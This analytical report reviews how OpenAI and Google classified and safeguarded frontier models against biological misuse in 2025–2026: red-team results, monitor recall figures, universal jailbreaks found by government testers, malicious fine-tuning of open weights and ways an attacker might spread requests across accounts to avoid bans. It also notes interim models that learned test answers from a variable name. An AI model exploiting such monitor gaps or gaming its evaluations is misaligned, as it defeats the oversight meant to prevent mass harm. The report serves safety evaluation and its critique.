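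Anthropic had left a similar gap in May, when it applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was the less capable of the two, but Stein-Perlman answered that a less capable model can still be dangerous. The same reply applies to o3, and Stein-Perlman returned to it in August, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They had claimed that the previous generation did not, but in Stein-Perlman's judgement they "certainly didn't show that".

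If o3 was already dangerous, OpenAI deserves less credit for its caution in July, because the precaution came at least one model late. But a company that expects to be criticized for not acting sooner has an incentive never to take such precautions. OpenAI was probably right to treat ChatGPT agent as High, and its own published evidence probably gave it nearly as much reason to do so with o3.

Transformer raised a more basic concern, that the public was relying on the companies' goodwill. It cited xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without publishing any safety information. OpenAI's classification was voluntary, and its value to anyone else depended on what the company then did to prevent misuse of the agent. Stein-Perlman made a similar point, that companies had argued until the spring of 2025 that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but were now arguing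 that safeguards made them safe.

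## ChatGPT agent: the safeguards that came with the High label

Under OpenAI's framework, the company can release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. ChatGPT agent was the first model to trigger that rule. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a review of the product, quotes a thread in which Gu wrote that work under the framework had until then meant analysing capabilities and planning safeguards, and that safeguards were now "an operational requirement".

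OpenAI's framework lets the company argue that its safeguards are sufficient because users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or because only people it trusts have access. It needs at least one of these arguments for each plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI was selling ChatGPT agent to ordinary subscribers, so it could not plausibly use the third argument. It made the first two, and added that its security would make it harder for anyone to steal a helpful-only version.

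### Two routes to harm

OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology on a threat model, an account of who might misuse the agent, how, and where it would help them most. The threat model covers two routes. In the first, a novice uses the agent to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it, the danger the High threshold describes. In the second, an expert uses it to create, modify and deploy a known threat.

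The expert route falls between OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds because it involves neither novices nor new threats. Outside specialists raised it as a concern, and OpenAI put protections in place before the launch. In April, the company had been less concerned about o3's help to experts. The expert route also includes some of the people OpenAI's seven expert testers expected to benefit most, such as experienced graduate students. Both routes need much the same safeguards, because the refusals and monitors respond to what the agent is about to reveal, regardless of the user's training.

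The specialists also mapped the steps an attacker would have to take. They called a step critical if an attacker could not skip it, several kinds of attacker would face it, and a model could be central to completing it. OpenAI concluded from this work that an attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months. A single leaked answer would therefore matter less than a reliable way of getting answers, so OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests.

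OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and about the kinds of help a model can give. The estimate of weeks or months looks especially sensitive to the kind of help, because an attacker needs fewer requests if the model does more work on each one.

### What OpenAI put in place

The first safeguard was the model's training. OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories, which Teran compared to traffic lights. The agent must refuse all requests for help with weapons, because such requests have practically no legitimate use. On high-risk dual-use topics, which matter to vaccine researchers as well as attackers, it may answer only in general terms. It can give basic scientific explanations freely. OpenAI had explained in June that the limit on dual-use answers withholds step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting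 from the general public, so honest researchers lose some help too.

A two-stage monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier first flags content about biology. A slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to one of the three categories and determines whether the user may see it.

In addition to the monitor, automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats look for people who are trying to make a weapon. OpenAI bans their accounts, tries to stop them from coming back under new ones, and may inform the police in extreme cases. A separate team fixes weaknesses found after release through social media, the agent's traffic or a bug bounty.

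OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety challenge, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI vetted applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all findings. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after the release, so the bounty could not inform the decision to launch. A year later OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme for newer models and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

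OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on dual-use topics. It would still block requests for help with weapons. Teran asked what vetting would make this safe. OpenAI had said only that it would consider an applicant's safety and security controls and the intended use. The company has since applied the same idea to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes OpenAI's offer of sponsored access to trusted developers working on projects such as early detection of outbreaks.

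### How the layers performed

OpenAI tested the model's training without the other layers, on two sets of difficult prompts. One came from red-teamers with relevant doctorates who had tried to extract forbidden information, and the other was a sample resembling real traffic, filtered to keep mainly dangerous and borderline requests. The agent responded safely to 87.9 per cent of the first set and 96.9 per cent of the second, compared with 77.9 and 90.5 per cent for o4-mini. It therefore gave a little under half fewer unsafe responses than o4-mini on the first set and about two thirds fewer on the second. OpenAI gave no figures for o3, which is more closely related to the agent than o4-mini is.

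The monitor's two important measures are recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The fast classifier had a recall of 96.0 per cent and a precision of 73.7 per cent on a sample resembling real traffic. OpenAI had set it to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content and accepted the resulting false alarms. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8 per cent and a precision of 64.7 per cent, so it missed about one dangerous item in six, and about a third of the items it flagged were acceptable.

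That recall is far below the "near perfection" Heidecke had called for in June. However, OpenAI built the test set to be hard, with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases that biologists had to label by hand. The monitor probably catches more of the dangerous content in ordinary traffic, but OpenAI did not publish that figure. Heidecke had also told Axios that people would need to quickly spot whatever the automated systems missed and act before it caused harm.

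A rough calculation shows why human review matters. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer to 12 per cent of an attacker's prompts, as it did on the red-teamers' set, and the monitor stops 84 per cent of those answers. About 2 per cent of attempts would then succeed, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an almost 90 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Real attempts are not independent, and the two percentages come from different test sets, so the result is only illustrative. But the same attacker would also have set off the monitor about ten times, and reviewers could act on those alerts.

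OpenAI also tested the reviewers by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process. The process placed every active red-teamer in the queue for human review, and staff banned all the accounts. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report how long the bans took or whether the red-teamers had tried to avoid attention. Red-teamers who attack a system for days are probably easier to spot than someone who mixes a few dangerous questions into months of ordinary use.

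### What the red-teamers found

Sixteen specialists from OpenAI's network of testers attacked a version of ChatGPT agent with early safeguards. All had biosafety-relevant doctorates and had tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before. They made 179 submissions, and judged the agent's behaviour unsafe in 110 and safe but worth reviewing in the other 69, including 25 where it had been too cautious.

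Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It did not publish how many fell into each group, so it is unclear how far the sixteen reflect gaps in the early safeguards rather than overly strict scoring.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches and tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of protection but not all. FAR.AI thought the protections relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools. It considered this sturdier than checking only the final answer, but said it could be a single point of failure. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.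 Forty hours is short compared with the weeks or months in OpenAI's threat model. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the safeguards on GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, were stronger than o3's, but that FAR.AI's testers bypassed all the real-time ones, a weakness OpenAI fixed before release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did the deepest testing. It started with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and over four rounds of attack and repair it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The institute had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, including access to OpenAI's unpublished policy text and the reasoning of its monitors.

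According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published in September, UK AISI began testing the company's biological safeguards in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed faults in the product's setup that let harmful content through unchecked. OpenAI had switched off its account bans so that the testers could keep working.

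OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, which would probably get a real attacker banned. This is the best public evidence that the safeguards worked, but AISI could still find universal attacks. Protection therefore depends on whether OpenAI notices the attacker in time. Because bans were turned off, these tests could not show that it would.

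### The novice quiz study

OpenAI also studied whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, would help beginners. Experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background first tried out the method. A contractor then recruited people with STEM backgrounds outside biology. After at least a day of getting used to ChatGPT agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and one about anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions with partial credit. Participants used ChatGPT agent for one quiz, and search engines and other resources but no language model for the other.

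OpenAI published the average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The effect sizes in the last column follow from those figures.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.41) |

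The effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. OpenAI did not publish standard deviations, but they can be estimated from its confidence intervals, because the margin after each "±" is about 1.96 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of people. For the abrin quiz, this gives a standard deviation of about 13.5 points without the agent (4.3 ÷ 1.96 × √38) and about 27.9 points with it (7.9 ÷ 1.96 × √48). Pooling the two gives about 22.7 points, so the effect size is 5.8 ÷ 22.7, or about 0.26. The same steps for anthrax give a pooled standard deviation of 27.1 points and an effect size of about −0.03.

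OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6, which it called large. On the abrin quiz, an effect of that size would have raised the average from about 45 per cent to 58 per cent. OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These are evidence only against an effect above 0.6, so they don't show that the agent made no difference. Even that evidence is limited, because the interval in the table extends to 0.69.

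A moderate effect on the abrin quiz is therefore quite possible. With groups of this size, a true effect of 0.4, or about nine points, would fail to reach statistical significance roughly half the time. An average can also hide a few people who gained a lot. Scores on the abrin quiz were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. This may be chance, but the seven experts had worried that a minority of resourceful, persistent novices might gain a lot.

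Some of the gain on abrin may have come from the people and not the agent. The group sizes suggest that the same 48 people had the agent for the abrin quiz and did not have it for the anthrax quiz. If so, they did slightly better than the other group on both quizzes, and may have been a little stronger. Averaging the two differences cancels out any such advantage and leaves a gain of about 2.5 points, which is small and well within the margin of error.

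The participants used the product with its safeguards on, and refusals alone could have kept their scores close to those of people using a search engine. The quizzes are therefore weak evidence of whether the model had High capability, and summaries that cite them as a measurement of novice uplift are mistaken. A third group using a helpful-only model could have shown whether the safeguards were blocking help that the model could have given. The study did, however, compare the agent with something close to the tools of 2021, which OpenAI's capability tests did not.

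The study is somewhat more useful as a test of safeguards, but an hour-long quiz is a poor match for an attacker who persists for weeks. In its framework, OpenAI had called it "flawed" to judge safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, and had promised to assess each safeguard separately. The quiz study comes close to the method OpenAI had rejected. Yet OpenAI relied on it to judge that there was a low risk of someone collecting dangerous information a little at a time. OpenAI's reason was that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is a stronger conclusion than the study can support, because it could rule out only large effects.

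### Whether this met the High standard

The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, but outsiders cannot easily check this. In April, AI Lab Watch had called the High standard "super vague" and thought it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach. The public summary gives only one such level, a 95 per cent recall target for the fast classifier, so readers cannot tell whether the reasoning model's 83.8 per cent passed. The others may be in the internal Safeguards Report, since OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers.

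The argument about bans has a similar gap. An attacker with several accounts could spread suspicious requests across them, and the framework suggests testing how many accounts red-teamers can open without detection. OpenAI described measures against people who return under new accounts but published no such test. OpenAI also stated without qualification that users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes in its threat model, but acknowledged elsewhere in the card that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered that risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried would risk a ban, and it expected to fix any that became public.

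OpenAI does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. Its September account comes closest. It shows how the safeguards improved under sustained attack and gives the UK institute's opinion of them, but it still omits the pass marks and the results for enforcement against several accounts.

Security is even harder to judge. For a High model, the framework requires measures such as strict limits on employees' access, several layers of defence, regular checks by independent auditors, and public summaries of the findings. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published two short paragraphs on access controls, monitoring, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal insiders, much of it repeated from its June post. It did not state whether it had met the High security standard, and it mentioned no audit. In April, AI Lab Watch had objected that the framework's security principles were too general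 for anyone to use them to evaluate a company's security, and that they lacked accountability. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the monitor or the bans, so the argument for release depends partly on security, the least documented of the safeguards.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, also tested the agent and found two security flaws in the product that summer. Together they could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These flaws are not evidence of how well OpenAI protected the model itself.

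According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused a significant number of research projects in August 2026 until they could meet a tougher security standard. It did so because of the hacking ability of a newer model, Astra, so the pause is not evidence that ChatGPT agent's weights were poorly protected in 2025.

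## GPT-5 and later OpenAI models, August 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and also treated it as High. GPT-5 is a family of models with a router that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that succeeded o3. The High classification applied to gpt-5-thinking. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated almost word for word that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and that the company was taking a precautionary approach.

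### GPT-5 and the argument from readiness

In July OpenAI had justified the High label for the agent by arguing that it was a small step beyond models already close to the threshold. In August OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-5. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that OpenAI was applying the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might be more capable. OpenAI had also described deep research and o3 as on the cusp but rated both below High, so models with the same description could now receive either classification.

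GPT-5 was barely more capable in biology than earlier models, so the argument from small steps would not have worked for it. OpenAI reran the question sets it had used in July, with a harder version of the virology test in which a model must pick out every correct statement. Every model still beat the experts' score of 22.1 per cent on that test. On ProtocolQA, ChatGPT agent kept the highest score, and all the models stayed below the median scientist's 42 per cent. On the tacit knowledge questions, o3 still scored highest.

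OpenAI also added a new question set, TroubleshootingBench, to test know-how that is not online. Scientists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. Twelve experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent, as its indicative threshold. It had not given such a threshold for any of the July sets. GPT-5 scored highest, but only one percentage point above o3, a difference of one or two of the 156 questions.

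SecureBio got much the same result from its own tests, running each one ten times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 averaged 41.4 per cent and o3 42.0, compared with 22.6 for human experts. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on practical work with human pathogens (53.7 against 58.3) but higher on World-Class Biology (47.6 against 44.1). On Pelagic, a long design task, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 0.825 and that of o3 scored 0.830. On programming a laboratory robot, GPT-5 scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in these longer tasks.

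SecureBio's results also suggest that a tester who relies only on the helpful-only version could underestimate a model. The helpful-only GPT-5 scored 42.9 per cent on the pathogen test, almost 11 points below the ordinary version, and the gap for o3 was similar. The training that removes refusals may also remove some ability, although the two GPT-5 versions were about two weeks apart, so other differences may have contributed.

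Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 in 18 areas of harm, including CBRN uplift for novices and experts, and judged it "qualitatively safer" than o3. That judgment partly reflects how readily GPT-5 refuses requests, so it is weak evidence about the model's underlying knowledge.

If the Safety Advisory Group was right in April that o3 was below High, GPT-5's test results gave it little reason to decide differently in August. OpenAI had practical reasons to label GPT-5 High anyway. It already had the safeguards, it planned to keep updating the model, and switching protections on partway through a product's life is harder than leaving them on. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that readers can infer almost nothing about GPT-5's capability from the label.

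### gpt-oss, where safeguards could not follow the model

OpenAI could not take the same precaution with gpt-oss, the models whose weights it had published two days before GPT-5. OpenAI's monitor and account bans do not cover people who run the weights themselves, and those people can train the refusals out of the models. No safeguards would last, so OpenAI could only choose whether to publish. It therefore needed evidence that the models were below High and would stay there after a capable attacker had modified them.

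Wallace and colleagues acted as that attacker. They trained the model further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser available, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained another version on hacking competitions. This was a more demanding test than using a helpful-only model, because it tried to add skill as well as remove refusals. The biology version was less capable than o3. It was slightly more capable than other companies' open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance what was already available. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

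The comparison with o3 looked weaker two days later, when OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High although SecureBio had found it broadly similar to o3. OpenAI thus used ability at about o3's level as evidence that gpt-oss, which it could never recall, was safe, and as grounds for full safeguards on GPT-5, which it could change at any time. The two decisions are partly consistent. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, and OpenAI labelled GPT-5 High mainly because of future updates, which the published weights would not receive from OpenAI. But other people can keep improving the weights, and the software around them, for years. A mistaken release of open weights is also harder to undo, which would normally call for stricter evidence.

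The comparison with other open models addresses a separate question, whether publication makes any difference to an attacker who could download something almost as good. The question is reasonable, but the baseline for this comparison rises with every release. The High threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so the existence of other open models is no defence under it.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

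OpenAI kept testing biology in its later releases, including GPT-5.2 in December 2025, whose system card again lists the virology troubleshooting test. By July 2026 it had a new generation, GPT-5.6, in three sizes: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fast Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again cautiously describes the company as "treating" all three as High in biology and chemistry. By then it was also treating them as High in cybersecurity.

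The table covers GPT-5 and the main releases from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Classification in biology and chemistry | New evidence | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | "treat" as High; "on the cusp" | one new test; about level with o3 | no separate tests |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | "treating" as High | Sol well above GPT-5 on two SecureBio tests | Sol below the thresholds on three design tests |
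| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "reaches" High, but also "precautionarily treated as High" | above the thresholds on three of four tests | below the thresholds on four current design tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | High | Astra better in virology, worse in some other areas | separate tests; not rated Critical |

An August update to GPT-5.6 introduced new versions of Sol and Luna, and OpenAI treated both as High. The same update gave free users a new default model. OpenAI had sold ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers, so the precaution now applied to many more users, and much depended on how well the safeguards worked.

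On that point SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reported mixed results. SecureBio used BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts that tests whether a model can tell them apart. Sol answered 99 per cent of the safe prompts but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. SecureBio and OpenAI may define high-risk prompts differently, but about a third is a large share for a model under High safeguards not to refuse.

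### GPT-6 Astra: "reaches" and "precautionarily treated"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states at the start of its assessment that OpenAI had determined that Astra "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Its detailed section on biology states that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further evidence from wet-laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The detailed section is the better guide because it gives the reasoning, whereas the opening presents the precautionary classification as a finding.

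OpenAI's reasoning starts from the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and working out why an experiment failed. It used four tests to measure these skills in its models, and by this period it was publishing an indicative threshold for each.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
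|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI now trains its models to decline or only partly answer biological questions that are too sensitive, and they do this in tests too. To correct for this, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in the last column. This gives an upper bound on the model's score, which reduces the risk of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. OpenAI attributed most of the large jump in some of Astra's scores to these refusals, not to greater ability.

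On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra passes depends on the correction for refusals. Astra got about 38 of the 60 questions right and refused about 16, so it was right on about 86 per cent of those it answered. It would have passed if it had done equally well on the questions it refused. If it had only guessed at them, with a one-in-four chance on each, it would have scored about 70 per cent and failed. OpenAI's upper bound doesn't show which case is right, although testing a helpful-only version might have.

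ProtocolQA is the exception. Astra, released more than a year after ChatGPT agent, still scored just under the median scientist's 42 per cent before the correction. Failing the test would normally be strong evidence against High capability, but OpenAI did not treat it that way, and was probably right. Scores on ProtocolQA have hardly changed while models improved on other tests, so the questions or the grading may be partly at fault.

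OpenAI also thought that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench might be saturated, and was considering dropping both. The evidence for High would then consist of Astra's pass on the virology test and its fail on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had already used these two question sets in some form on ChatGPT agent.

In SecureBio's tests, Astra scored 57.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, 16 points above GPT-5, and 65.9 per cent on the pathogen test, 12 points above. The comparison is a little rough because SecureBio's 2026 scores leave out refused questions, but refusals on these tests had been rare in 2025. Much of the gain had come before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 66.5 per cent on the pathogen test and 67.6 per cent on World-Class Biology, where Astra scored 61.6. Astra did better than Sol at long tasks. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, Astra's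 helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for Sol.

Models had therefore become considerably better at answering hard biology questions since August 2025. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High when it was level with o3, so it had much more reason to treat GPT-5.6 or Astra as High. But the scores are still proxies for what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

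### Whether OpenAI considered Critical

For GPT-5, OpenAI used its general biology tests as indicators for both the High and Critical capability levels. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it had separate tests for Critical, which covers novel threats and fully automated production. OpenAI believed the obstacles included coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens, and it used harmless design problems as proxies.

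The current set has four tests. Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, how small changes would affect a human protein, how well existing coronavirus proteins would work with animal cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Three of the tests were new and used unpublished laboratory results, so the model could not look up the answers.

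Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests. On the first, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and Sol had scored 0.529. It scored 0.40 on the human protein test, where the threshold was 0.60, and 0.42 on the coronavirus test, where it was 0.75. A new helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the protein test and 0.45 on the coronavirus test. On the last test, where lower is better, the helpful-only version scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical but should keep its High safeguards.

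The margins on the last three tests are reassuringly wide, but the thresholds are provisional. OpenAI wrote that setting them was difficult and that it had relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It had also just retired two older tests. In one, the model had to find the only protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions learned this from the name of a variable in the test software. Astra still scored zero on that test, and Sol 7.6 per cent, so the leak did not produce a false alarm.

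All four tests are about design, which is only part of the definition of Critical. The other part, a model that carries out the whole production cycle through laboratory equipment, got less attention in this set. OpenAI began to look at something closer to this with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that a company called Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, using three harmless organisms. Another new test, Bio-Probe, used 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results would support. OpenAI called all of this exploratory, so the results carried less weight in the classification than a threshold would.

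OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests for High and Critical capability separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the new models, Astra and Sol, stayed at High in biology and chemistry and at Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) records that the company had also run the four design tests on its life-science model in late October.

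SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no "distinct step change" in biology. The new model gained about three points on the virology test, to roughly 61 per cent, and improved modestly on the pathogen test, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

The more important finding came from SecureBio's test of whether a model will help get around the screening that DNA suppliers carry out on orders. With the outer classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. Versions with the full safeguards blocked every request throughout, but the early version would have been much less protected against anyone who got past the classifiers. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, less than three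 weeks before the launch. Before the launch, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

### What OpenAI's rules now say

In September 2026 OpenAI still judged its models' biological capability by the High and Critical thresholds of its Preparedness Framework. It had added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it keeps the same capability thresholds. The second of its three tiers for CBRN weapons repeats the High definition, including the 2021 baseline, and the third repeats the Critical definition.

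OpenAI added a description of the precaution itself. It wrote that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence", and gave this as an example of a safety margin. The new passage acknowledges a practice that the Preparedness Framework had left to discretion, but does not oblige OpenAI to repeat it. It also does not specify how much doubt is enough, so it remains unclear why OpenAI could rule out High capability for o3 in April 2025 but not for GPT-5 in August.

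OpenAI also wrote that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. If so, no score on the question sets could confirm High capability, even one far above the experts' scores. The document's examples of what a model in each tier might do make the definitions a little easier to test. A second-tier model provides information similar to what a person would get from a specialist and enables successful troubleshooting. By that description, ChatGPT agent was already close in July 2025, since the experts who tried it compared its answers to a specialist's. But the first-tier examples also include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance, so the boundary between the tiers is still unclear.

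In August 2026 OpenAI thought that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it cited its June 2025 preparations in biology as the precedent for strengthening safeguards early. Within weeks it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it announced that it now believed the model met the threshold. During testing, the model had found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in working attacks. Evaluators can confirm this kind of capability by letting a model attack software in a sealed environment, but they can't do the same with a biological weapon, which is why OpenAI still described its biological classification as precautionary more than a year after first applying it.

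OpenAI has said that studies of uplift in wet laboratories, which it had already begun to use alongside its tests, might justify lifting the High classification. It has not said how small the benefit to novices would have to be, on which tasks, or in how large a study. It also has not said what result would confirm the capability, and it has little practical reason to, because a High model needs the same safeguards whether OpenAI has confirmed its capability or only failed to rule it out. Only a negative result would change anything for a model that OpenAI hosts, but a positive one would matter more for the next open-weight release, because OpenAI would have to show that the model is below the threshold and could no longer use o3 as a baseline without first establishing how much help o3 gives.

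## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025: Google's early warning

Google released Deep Think after a dispute over its previous model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out as a public preview in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three sets of voluntary promises that Google seemed to have broken: to the White House in 2023, to the G7 countries later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the White House promise, Google agreed to publish safety reports on its major releases, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could do so responsibly. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way. It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model.

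Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". Bankston suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release or was now holding back results until a model left the preview stage. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a longer report once the Gemini 2.5 family was generally available.

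Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, suggests another explanation. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had already made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL. The alert thresholds are meant to allow this kind of inference, because Google assumes that if a model stays under one, models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the CCL. That assumption holds only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, but a company that accepts it can release a model before it has finished testing it. The Seoul commitments seem to ask for more, and PauseAI, a campaign group critical of Google, pointed to their promise to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model".

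### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an alert for cyberattacks only

In the promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), dated 17 June, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL. But the model had reached the alert threshold for helping with major cyberattacks, and had solved 6 of 12 challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the cyberattack CCL within months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

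Google reported no such alert for CBRN weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accurate and detailed technical answers, and Google thought it might lower barriers at several stages for an attacker with few resources. But Google called the benefit over web search "incremental" and noted that users could already get much of this material from Gemini 2.0. Google decided the model was below the CCL because it did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks, the difficult steps that an attack depends on.

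Requiring help at every bottleneck is stricter than the CCL's own definition, which calls for significant assistance and a substantial increase in ability. A model could meet that definition by making several steps much easier without helping at every one. A reader of the framework would not expect Google to apply the stricter test, though it has some logic, because an attacker who can't complete one necessary step will fail regardless of help with the others.

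Outside testers reached similar conclusions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one exercise, specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a set mission, limited resources and a deadline. They used the model to put together a plan, which graders assessed for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model was often accurate, but its steps were too general to enable a malicious actor. A separate group found its radiological and nuclear answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Both groups tested a preview from early May, not the final model, and had the same control over safety filters as users of Google's developer site.

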